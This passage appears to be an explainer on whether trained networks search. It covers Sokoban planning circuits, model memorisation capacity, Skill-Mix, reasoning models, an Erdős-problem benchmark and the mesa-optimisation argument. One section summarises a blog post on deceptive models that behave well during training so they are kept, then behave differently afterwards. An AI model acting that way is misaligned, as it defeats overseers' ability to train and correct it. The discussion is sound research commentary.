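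Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square. It did far better than a similar probe given the board itself, so the network must have computed much of this information. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the arrows predicted the moves that followed with steadily increasing accuracy.

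To test whether the network uses these routes, they designed 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could. The network normally takes the short route. They changed its memory so that the squares on the short route were marked "never" and the start of the long route was marked with an arrow pointing along it. As a control, they made changes of similar size using random probes. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

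| Route changed | Type of probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | Trained | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | Trained | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random changes also sometimes sent the player or box the long way, and their success varied widely between random probes. The evidence for boxes is therefore clearest in the third layer.

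These levels were simple and made for the experiment. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test, changing single steps of the plan in difficult levels. Changing a box's planned direction altered its actual direction as intended in 49.3% of attempts. Changes that would trap a box tended to fail. When they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Changing the player's direction worked much less often, at 7.1% by the first measure and 20.7% by the second.

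The two studies used different tests, which may explain why they seem to disagree about the player's route. A plan for the player matters only when the player isn't pushing a box, because during a push the box's route determines the player's next step. In the simple levels, the player had to choose a path before reaching any box.

### How a route grows

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism, based on an examination of the 2024 network's parameters. The network's memory has 96 *channels*, each with one number per square. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means the network will push a box right from there. The researchers identified 59 channels that hold parts of the plan this way.

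They checked this by stopping channels from carrying information from one step to the next. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the success rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Doing it to 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

A plan forms over several rounds of computation:

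1. The network detects the boxes, targets and player, and raises the numbers on a few nearby squares. This creates short pieces of route that lead away from the boxes and into the targets.
2. In each round, small patterns of parameters called *kernels* extend these pieces by a square. Some kernels work forwards from the boxes, and others work backwards from the targets.
3. Weaker kernels start turns by passing activity from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. Because they are weaker, a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight ahead.
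4. Obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels, which stop a route from growing through a wall.
5. If a route has reached a dead end, the extension kernels carry the negative numbers back along it. This weakens the route, so a different branch can grow.
6. Where two directions compete for the same square, each reduces the other's number. The stronger direction soon suppresses the weaker one.

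The network copies the box's route into the channels for the player's movements and finds a path for the player to reach the box. It then moves the player in the direction stored at the player's square. If two boxes must cross the same square, separate long-term channels store the later push until the earlier one is finished.

In one test level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared almost immediately, but within two steps only the downward one was still active, because the connections slightly favour it. When the researchers removed the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

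The researchers used another level to test how the network retreats from dead ends. A route growing backwards from the target went up, turned right and ran into a wall. Negative numbers then spread back along it to an earlier junction, where a different branch grew and reached the box. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated this change in cases, taken from 512 levels, in which a planned route had suddenly weakened. It prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other functions.

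### Whether this is search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. They found no sign that it held several plans at once, and no number that recorded how good each plan was. The extra time a level required was only weakly related to the number of states that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The 2025 study removes the first of these reasons by showing competing routes in the network's memory at the same time.

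The network also predicts some of the results of its moves. The extension kernels encode that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right, and the negative numbers mark pushes that a wall would block. But the 2025 study describes predictions about separate squares, not a complete picture of the board after a series of pushes. A chess program that searches has a complete picture of the board for every position it examines.

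The strength of each route's numbers determines which of two routes the network chooses. To find out what that strength measures, Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one of 13 squares and one of seven. Each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer route, although every extra step reduces the reward. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter one. So the network tends to choose the route that connects first, which is usually also the shorter one because routes normally grow at the same speed.

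The 2025 study goes further and describes the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. It argues that the numbers in the path channels work somewhat like estimates of value, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network uses them to choose. The study acknowledges that these numbers don't reflect the penalty for a longer path.

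The network applies fixed rules to neighbouring squares, much as column addition applies fixed rules to digits. This doesn't rule out planning, because a planning program also consists of fixed rules. What matters is what the rules compute. This network builds routes, detects that some lead nowhere, and replaces them before the player has moved, whereas column addition never begins a wrong total and then abandons it. Bush and colleagues also give examples in which the network changed its plan when walls appeared or disappeared.

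The network performs a limited form of search over consequences. It generates alternatives and rejects some because of where they lead, but when more than one route works, it doesn't choose between them by comparing how good their results would be. This is stronger evidence of search than researchers have found in chess networks.

### A design that suits path-finding

The network's design suits this puzzle unusually well, although nobody built a planner into it. The memory has a place for each square of the board, and each layer passes information between neighbouring squares, so a route can extend through the memory as a box would move across the board. The network with a differently arranged memory did much worse, which suggests that this design matters. Many other problems have no spatial layout that a network's memory could copy so directly.

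A few other networks show similar signs of planning. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that a smaller version, with one layer that runs once per move, also improves its plan when given more time. A network with no memory also held readable plans, but it had to build each one from scratch in a single pass through its layers. Researchers have traced the detailed mechanism only in the main design. The 2025 team found similar channels and kernels in four more separately trained copies, and most copies also had the connections that suppress competing directions. Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on all three studies of the networks' internals, so they aren't fully independent.

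The mechanism also weakens over long distances because the numbers fade as a route grows. The network solved levels with a single zigzag corridor up to a size of 15 × 15. Multiplying the parameters that update its memory by 1.2 raised this limit to 25 × 25, but larger increases could make the plans chaotic or trap them in loops. In a collection of levels made for people, an adapted version solved 64 of the 484 that were more than ten squares long and wide.

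Much less is known about how the network coordinates several boxes. The 2025 study can't explain when it switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. In one level, the network keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. Much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes blocking each other, and here conventional search still had an advantage in the original experiments. The best network that Guez and colleagues tried on their hardest levels solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94%, but took ten hours.

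## Language models: new combinations of known skills

The networks for chess and Sokoban each trained on one kind of problem, but a language model trains on a large share of everything people have published, which already contains answers to many questions. A good answer may therefore be recalled from that text, and how often that can happen depends on how much text the model can store.

### How much text fits in a model

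*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage by training small models on random text. Random text has no regularities, so a model can predict it only by storing it. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048, so a token carried log₂(2,048) = 11 bits and a sequence carried 704 bits.

The measurement relies on compression. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and a standard code can use these probabilities to encode a token with probability p in log₂(1/p) bits. A model that has stored nothing gives each token a probability of 1/2,048, so the code needs 11 bits per token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, the code needs only one bit, and the other ten must be in the model. The total saving over all the training sequences is the number of bits the model has stored.

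Models stored small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total amount stored levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took its maximum as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored up to about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 of the random sequences. Models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters had a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits of precision for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

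Llama3-8B, the eight-billion-parameter model from the addition studies, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is enough for about 5.8 billion words at Shieber's allowance of five bits per English word. If a token averages three quarters of a word, the training text had about 11 trillion words, so the model could store roughly one in 2,000 of them.

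This extrapolates the measurement to a model 400 times larger than any in the random-text experiments, and other set-ups give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about two bits per parameter, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 bits per parameter using random labels. But even if the model used all 16 bits of every parameter for storage, it could hold only about one word in 440 of its training text. This limit applies to the total amount stored, so the model can still contain a famous passage word for word if the passage appears thousands of times in the training text.

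Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text without duplicates. The models stored details of individual passages until they ran out of room. When trained on more text than they could store, they stored less about each passage and became better at predicting new ones. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to share information between passages. Lack of room can't be the only cause of generalisation, though, because the network that learned addition modulo 113 had enough room to memorise every training pair.

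They also gave the models the start of a training passage and checked whether the models completed it exactly. Models trained on the largest datasets did so about as often for training passages as for passages they had never seen. So a model can reproduce training text exactly by predicting it, without having memorized it.

### Combinations of skills

A limit on storage doesn't show that any particular answer is new. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) approach this problem by counting combinations of skills. They treat understanding a passage as applying several skills at once. For example, in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," working out who "they" are takes some grammar, an understanding of "because", and knowledge of councils and demonstrations.

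Suppose there are 10,000 skills, which form about 416 trillion sets of four. Suppose also that Llama's 15 trillion training tokens are divided into passages of 100 tokens, and that each passage uses eight skills. Eight skills contain 70 sets of four, so the 150 billion passages could demonstrate at most 10.5 trillion sets, or 2.5% of the total. A model that could handle 10% of all the sets would therefore have to handle many it had never seen. Arora and Goyal compare this with Chomsky's argument that children learn more than the sentences they hear could teach them.

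Arora and Goyal also argue that skill at combinations should grow with the size of the model. Part of a model's prediction error comes from the unpredictability of language and never goes away. The rest roughly halves when both the model and its training text become ten times larger. Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of passages. If the passages are joined in pairs, at most 20% of the pairs contain a misunderstanding. A model with half the error misunderstands 5% of single passages and therefore at most 10% of pairs. A pair uses twice as many skills as one passage, and these skills can be grouped in twos. Arora and Goyal therefore conclude that the larger model is at least as competent at pairs of skills as the smaller one was at single skills. Another tenfold increase extends this to sets of four.

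The proof assumes that passages draw their skills at random, that multiple-choice questions can expose a model's misunderstandings, and that the error keeps falling as models grow. The conclusion depends heavily on the last assumption, because if nearly every new passage contains a new combination, a model that keeps improving on new passages must already be handling new combinations. The theory predicts how fast this ability should grow but does not identify the process inside the model that produces it.

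### The Skill-Mix test

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a test in *Skill-Mix*. They collected 101 skills with entries or listings on Wikipedia, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. In each trial, a model is given k skills and one topic, chosen at random, and must write a short text on the topic that uses all k skills. The text may have at most k − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence must use two or more skills.

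One task asked for a text about duelling that used four skills: self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism and everyday physics. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote as a duellist whose victory was "as certain as an object's fall to the ground" and who blamed any defeat on an uneven battlefield. The answer was one sentence too long, which GPT-4 corrected when asked to check. The researchers took the test themselves with four skills (k = 4) and needed more than seven minutes per answer.

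The table shows how often GPT-4 gave each model full marks. In the strict version, Yu and colleagues left out 17 common skills and allowed no credit for any skill the text mentioned by name.

| Skills combined (k) | LLaMA-2-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 53% | 94% | 95% |
| 3 | 2% | 20% | 68% | 66% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | – | 4% | 36% | 12% |
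| 6 | – | – | 29% | 8% |

The remaining 84 skills and 100 topics allow about 3.1 billion combinations with k = 5. Yu and colleagues put the training text at up to 50 billion sentences, so the combinations don't outnumber the sentences. Their argument depends instead on how rare the skills are. If a skill appears in a fraction p of texts, a topic in a fraction q, and there are L texts, the average number of texts that contain a given combination is

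p^k × q × L.

The upper estimates are p = 0.0144, q = 0.0022 and L = 5 × 10^10. With k = 4, these give 4.7 texts per combination, so GPT-4 could have seen most combinations. With k = 5, they give 0.068, so at most 6.8% of combinations appear in the training text. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen, over 40% of its successes would be on new ones. With k = 6, at most about 0.1% of combinations appear, and GPT-4 earned full marks on 8%, so nearly all its successes would be on new combinations.

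The formula treats skills as independent, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. If skills tend to occur together, their combinations will be more common than the formula predicts. Five skills form ten pairs, and if each pair were 6% more common than expected, the average for k = 5 could rise to 12% and the argument would fail. A training corpus 1.8 times larger would have the same effect, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4's corpus. The argument for k = 6 is much stronger, since it holds unless the estimate is wrong by a factor of about 80.

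The scores are less reliable. GPT-4 graded its own answers, and each score counts the best of three attempts. Yu and colleagues noticed that models give related models higher scores, although five human graders differed from each other by more than their average differed from GPT-4's. The strict scores also seem to cover only those of the original 100 combinations that contain no common skill. For k = 6, that would leave about a third of them, so the 8% score would represent only two or three answers.

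Skill-Mix is still good evidence against pure recall. But it isn't evidence of search in particular, because a writer could handle most of these tasks by applying a rule for each skill and making small adjustments to fit the skills together. The prompt also let the models review their first answer, and Yu and colleagues say this review could improve the answer a great deal.

### Familiar pieces in longer problems

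The skills illustrated in a Skill-Mix text need not depend on one another, but later steps in a calculation use the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake can make the final answer wrong. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models of that year on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two adjacent numbers. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%.

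The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications and 41,000 house puzzles with up to four houses. It became almost perfect on the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out the working didn't change this, and neither did continuing long after it had mastered the training sizes, in two runs that together cost $90,000. Dziri and colleagues suspect that multiplication was too difficult for the kind of delayed generalisation seen in modular addition. Storage may also have mattered. The answers to 1.8 million multiplications take up about 36 million bits, a tiny part of what a model as large as GPT-3 can hold, so a lack of space would not have forced the model to find a shorter method.

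Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph to see what the models had learned. For 7 × 49, the graph joins 7 × 9 = 63 to the digit 3 and a carry of 6, then joins 7 × 4 = 28 and the carry to 34, which gives 343. They checked how often each part of a test problem's graph had appeared in training. Parts of the problems that the models got right had appeared much more often. They conclude that the models match familiar pieces of calculation instead of applying a general method.

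That conclusion fits the failures on larger problems, but the matching alone doesn't establish it, because column addition also consists entirely of familiar pieces, the 200 digit facts. Column addition works on numbers of any length because its loop combines them correctly every time, which these models failed to do.

Dziri and colleagues also argue that long calculations are bound to go wrong. If each step has a probability ε of error, the chance of n correct steps in a row is (1 − ε)^n. At 99% accuracy per step, 100 steps succeed 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never. A model might also recover from a mistake, with some probability c at each step. The chance of being right after a very long calculation can then be no higher than

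c / (c + ε).

If ε is 1% and c is 0.1%, the limit is 9%. Dziri and colleagues think a low c is reasonable, because a calculation that has gone wrong rarely returns to the correct answer by luck. But a system that checks its work can also find and fix its errors. If checking raised c to 9%, the limit would be 90%. Their proof therefore applies best to models that write an answer straight through, as models in 2023 generally did.

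### Reasoning models and the Tower of Hanoi

Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compares reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, including DeepSeek's R1 with V3, on four puzzles of adjustable size. On the easiest versions, the ordinary models did as well or better while writing less. The reasoning models were clearly ahead on the medium versions, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest.

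One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A short rule solves it. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. But the solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for 15. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right and never corrects a mistake would solve the ten-disk puzzle about 36% of the time and the 15-disk puzzle almost never. So a model's score can fall to zero without any sudden loss of ability.

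*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits the language model Claude Opus with most of its writing, argues that the test's longest solutions exceeded what the models could output. At ten tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks takes over 300,000 tokens. Models succeeded when asked instead for a program that generates the moves. The comment also points out that some puzzles in another test, about pairs of people crossing a river in a small boat, had no solution, which *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms.

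The river-crossing objection is decisive, since failing an impossible puzzle shows nothing. For the Tower of Hanoi, the two sides are partly measuring different abilities. Writing a correct program shows that a model has the rule, while failing to carry out thousands of moves shows that it applies the rule unreliably. Models also failed when the original study gave them the rule in the prompt. These results provide little evidence about search, because the puzzle doesn't require it.

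The comparison also bears on the dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches models new combinations of skills or only makes them use old ones more reliably. The advantage on medium puzzles fits either answer, because average accuracy doesn't show whether the ordinary model could have found the same solutions with more attempts. If it would have found a solution once in 100 attempts, the training has mostly made a rare success common, but if it would have failed in any number of attempts, the training has probably taught something new.

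### Sixty-eight open problems

It can be unclear whether a model saw the answer to a puzzle or exam question in training, but an unsolved mathematical problem has no published solution to recall. In September 2026, Epoch AI, an organisation that measures progress in AI, reported a test on problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 of them. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 652 were unsolved, and Bloom picked 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult.

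In the test described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It could run programs, use mathematical software and consult 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, but it had no internet access and no human help. A separate checker accepted only complete proofs of the exact statement.

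Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

One of the two solutions concerns the primes that divide sums of pairs of numbers. For example, the pairs from 1, 2 and 3 add up to 3, 4 and 5, and the primes that divide these sums are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán proved that for n different numbers, the number of such primes grows at least in proportion to log n. Erdős later asked whether it always grows faster than log n, and Astra proved that it does. The other problem was whether certain infinite networks could need infinitely many colours if linked points must differ in colour. Astra proved that three colours are enough when the networks meet a strict enough condition. The solutions cost $247 and $218 and took 16 and 15 hours, respectively.

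Astra disproved a third statement in the same run, at a cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that result because Astra's prices weren't public at the time, and the test had therefore allowed it to spend nearly twice the intended budget. In further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the others all failed. The whole effort cost over $220,000.

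Announcements often leave out failures like these. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000, but that figure doesn't include how many other problems the model had tried. The success rate can be calculated when the list of problems is fixed, and Astra's was 3% on such a list.

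According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. This count includes solutions by anyone with any budget, so it isn't directly comparable to the original 3% score. That score may also understate what the models could do, because a correct argument earned no credit unless the model could write it in Lean. Epoch AI cites an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

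The variety in Astra's solutions is further evidence against recall, because a model that had stored one hidden solution would be more likely to repeat it. Astra solved the problem about sums four times, using what seem to be three different arguments. One showed that the number of primes grows at least like n^(1/8), another like n^(1/3) and the third like n^(1/2). Its six solutions to the colouring problem also seem to contain three arguments.

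It is harder to say how new the ideas are. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often rearrange known techniques, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change that everyone had missed. The proofs are unseen outputs, and many may be unseen combinations of familiar parts. Mathematicians have only begun to study whether any of them contains an unfamiliar part.

### Search in the text

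A language model produces one token at a time, running its network over the preceding text for each one. Each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps. If the model writes down an intermediate result, later passes can continue from it. The text serves as a memory, like Blockhead's markers, so the same network can keep working on a problem for hours.

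In the Erdős test, a model could draft a proof, run it through Lean, read the error messages and try again. It could also test a conjecture on small cases with a program, give part of the work to another copy of itself, and abandon an approach that wasn't working. Each attempt continued until Lean accepted a proof or the budget ran out. This is search over consequences, with test runs replacing some of the predictions. It is easier to observe than the search in any trained network so far, because it leaves a written record of the reasoning and the programs the model ran.

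These results are therefore the best support yet for the claim that solving hard new problems takes search. But trying proofs blindly would never have worked. If a proof has 100 steps and each could go ten ways, there are 10^100 candidates, and $300 pays for trying very few of them. The network must rule out most candidates when it proposes what to try. In Morozov and colleagues' cube solver, a network similarly proposes moves, and a small search corrects most of its failures.

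A single pass might propose a proof step by recalling a similar proof, by applying many small heuristics, or by looking ahead internally, as Leela's network seems to do in some chess positions. A correct proof doesn't show which method produced it, and the written working isn't a reliable guide either. Dziri and colleagues examined correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size absent from training, and found at least one error in the working for 82.3% of them. The models must therefore have reached those answers partly by another method.

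Researchers can learn more about a single pass by making a model answer immediately, without writing any working. The ordinary models in *The Illusion of Thinking* don't quite provide this test, because they still wrote out their solutions move by move, and each new pass could use the moves already written.

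## Trained networks: does a preference for short programs favour search?

Training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs score well. Nobody decides in advance whether the network will search during a single pass, so researchers have to work out afterwards what procedure it has learned. Some have tried to predict this from the training process, arguing that training favours short programs and that the shortest program for a complicated task is often a search.

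### The learned-optimiser argument

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents. The definition depends on how a system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because the person who designed it did the searching.

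Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible parameters. If the trained network is also an optimiser, it is called a *mesa-optimizer*, a term the 2025 Sokoban study borrowed. Its internal objective may differ from the training objective. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger gave the example of a network that learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, the network might get lost, go to the exit, or skilfully navigate to the arrow. Researchers can't tell from its behaviour in the small mazes which it will do, or whether it uses search or heuristics. Hubinger therefore thinks they need to ask which internal procedures training favours.

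One reason to expect search is that it adapts to new situations. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of options still under consideration. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the environment has N situations that each need a completely different policy. Training can tune the network separately for each situation, or it can build a search that supplies x bits whenever the network runs. If building the search costs f(x) bits, each situation receives

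(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits altogether. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x. With five situations, tuning alone gives each one 200 bits, while spending everything on search gives 100. With 50 situations, tuning alone gives only 20 bits each, but search still gives 100.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its result depends heavily on assuming that every situation needs a completely different policy. Each order of a shuffled pack also needs different instructions, yet insertion sort produces all of them. When one rule works everywhere, training doesn't have to split its effort N ways, so each situation receives P − f(x) + x bits. In the example, that is 1,000 − 9x, which is highest with no search. A large number of situations therefore favours search only if no short rule covers them, and counting the situations can't show whether such a rule exists.

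Search also generalises to a new situation only if the system correctly identifies the available actions, predicts their results and evaluates those results. An automated driver whose predictions ignore the longer stopping distance in rain can search carefully and still hit the car in front. A network has to learn to do all this from the same training situations it would use to learn rules.

### Compressing a policy into a search

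The other reason to expect search is that a search program can be very short. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a network on a single long maze. A route through 10,000 junctions with two exits each takes 10,000 bits to store, while a program that can search any maze takes only a few lines. If training favoured short programs strongly enough, the network might learn to solve all mazes after training on just one.

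This compares a search with a stored route, but a short rule can also solve some mazes without search. In a maze without loops, the rule blocks off every dead end except the start and the exit, and repeats until none are left. The remaining path is the solution. The rule examines one square and its neighbours at a time and never tries out candidate routes. So a preference for compact policies counts against storing the route but doesn't by itself favour search.

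Hubinger and colleagues accept that simple rules are enough for tic-tac-toe, but they thought a network trained to predict the value of each chess move would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play well. Networks trained this way now play strongly, but the best evidence of look-ahead comes from a different type of network and covers only selected tactical positions.

Search may still be the shortest method for some problems. One example is a game in which two players take turns adding A or B to a string. After each turn, a scrambling function called SHA-256 replaces the string with 256 new bits. The first player wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns. A short program can follow all 1,024 continuations and work backwards to find the best move. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 to have no exploitable regularities, so nobody knows a shortcut, and a table covering every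 possible 256-bit string would need about 10^77 entries. Most practical problems have far more structure than this game.

### Program length and running time

Even where a search is the shortest program, training may not favour it. Description length doesn't include running time, so by that measure alone, a program that would take longer than the age of the universe can rank above one that finishes in a second.

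The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that also counts time:

program length in bits + log₂(running time in steps).

The logarithm makes sense if the program is found by trial. There are 2^L programs of L bits, so running each for t steps takes 2^L × t steps in total, and the base-2 logarithm of that is L + log₂ t. One extra bit doubles the number of programs to try, which increases the total as much as running each program for twice as long.

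Levin's measure penalises running time very lightly. If each trial counts as one step, trying all 20! orders of 20 cards adds only 61 bits. The measure therefore ranks this search program above any set of rules that is more than 61 bits (about eight typed characters) longer, even if the rules finish in a single step. Insertion sort takes at most 190 comparisons, which adds eight bits, so it ranks above the search unless its program is more than about 53 bits longer.

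A network with a fixed number of layers can't run the program that tries every order, because it carries out the same number of operations in each pass, whatever values its parameters have. A model with eight billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. Even if each operation could test a whole order, the model would need about 150 million times as many operations to test them all.

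Circuits without loops have a similar limit. They use each gate only once per input, so they need a separate copy of the test for every order they try. The table compares three ways to sort 20 cards.

| Method | Program length | Bits added for time | Parts needed without loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | 1.5 × 10^20 bits | Under 10 | 2.4 × 10^18 answers |
| Trying every order | A few lines | 61 | 2.4 × 10^18 copies of the test |
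| Insertion sort | A few lines | 8 | 190 compare-and-swap steps |

Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on running time to work against search, because it would favour heuristics worked out in advance, during training. They speculated that the smallest circuit for a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. They also noted that developers use far more computing power to train most models than to run them once, which makes it more efficient to do the optimising during training.

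### Do the smallest circuits avoid search?

The blog post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* examines a related hope about safety, that a strong enough penalty on running time might eliminate *deceptive* models. A deceptive model behaves well during training so that training will keep it, then behaves differently afterwards. To do this, it has to spend time checking whether training is over, so the penalty would count against it.

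The post argues that this could fail when the task is itself to learn. For example, each problem might be to classify an image using a given set of labelled examples. A circuit that stores a separate solution for each problem grows with every problem added, while one learning procedure can solve them all. With enough problems, the smallest circuit might contain a learning procedure that searches through possible models. That procedure would not necessarily choose the smallest or fastest model, so it could still choose a deceptive one.

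One commenter thought the fastest program would skip the learning, since it could contain the finished policies and a series of tests to identify the current task. The post's author replied that a circuit's size includes its width as well as its depth, so a large table would need a large circuit. The author added that for a big enough family of problems, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, a method that repeatedly steps downhill would be hard to beat. The commenter agreed that a table wouldn't be the best choice there, but still expected good heuristics to be faster than a general search.

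Another commenter noticed that the formal proof never uses the assumption about search. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, some single task also has a deceptive smallest circuit. This makes two open questions equivalent without answering either. It is still only a conjecture that the smallest circuits for natural tasks contain a search.

### Spending a fixed computing budget

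Critics of the compression argument think it relies on intuitions from ordinary programming. A programmer's time usually costs more than a computer's, so people prefer short programs even if they run slowly. Training instead adjusts a computation of fixed size, with perhaps 50 steps in sequence and 100 million multiplications and additions in each. A search would use steps and memory that could instead improve the first guess. Within these limits, the critics think a loose collection of heuristics is more likely than a search.

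Defenders reply that a network could combine search with heuristics. It could learn heuristics that leave only a few promising options, then compare those, as some Rubik's Cube solvers do with an external search. The critics can accept this, but they point out that if heuristics have ruled out nearly every option, the search contributes very little to finding the answer.

Part of this dispute is about the word "search". Some defenders use it for any general problem-solving method. On that definition, the standard elimination method for linear equations is a search, although it calculates the answer directly and never compares candidates. Both sides agree that people solving hard problems tend to consider only a few complete solutions and spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies, but only the defenders call this search.

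Another defence relies on how many parameter settings produce each behaviour. If a simple behaviour has more settings than a complicated one, training from a random starting point is more likely to reach the simple one. Simple behaviours may well have more settings in large networks, but they don't in every model. If a model just multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, every setting produces a different behaviour, so a simple behaviour has no more settings than a complicated one.

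### Yudkowsky and Ngo on shallow and deep patterns

In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed how far a system could get by accumulating patterns. Yudkowsky described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns". He contrasted these with deep problem-solving patterns, which work across many tasks. A hard problem contains many subproblems, and he expected a strong enough training process to find one coherent way of solving them before finding a separate solution for each. He compared this to driving, where a system that learns to drive red cars will have learned almost everything it needs to drive blue ones.

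Yudkowsky expected the deep patterns to involve searching for actions that lead to a desired result. He argued that even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour because the world is complicated. A system that observes its situation and works out what to do could therefore be far smaller than an effective book of rules. Ngo agreed that this makes reasoning about consequences valuable.

Ngo himself thought there was "a continuous spectrum between pattern-memorisation and general intelligence". He argued that to memorise more patterns, a system has to represent them more abstractly and infer some parts from others, so it gradually builds a model of the world. He admitted he had moved towards this view only after seeing the GPT models, which makes their success weaker evidence for it. Yudkowsky replied that someone could accept this view and still doubt that GPT-like networks would ever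 match the depth of human understanding, or generalise from as few patterns as people do.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarised the debate and added that he expected heuristics to become "less and less shallow" until they produced the kind of plans that worried Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. Commenting on the summary, Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument" because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. He also rejected the idea that AI systems could safely do valuable research on AI safety if they relied on shallow heuristics. He thought such systems would be dangerous because of how powerful their work was, "not because of some particular narrow way of doing that work".

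Yudkowsky's notion of search is broader than search at run time. When he and Ngo discussed how a cat catches mice, he suggested that past successes and failures adjust many small parts of its brain, which later work like stored patterns. The cat may not be searching when it pounces, but its patterns all lead towards the mouse because of that earlier selection. This is close to amortised search. Showing that a network doesn't search at run time would therefore not address much of his argument.

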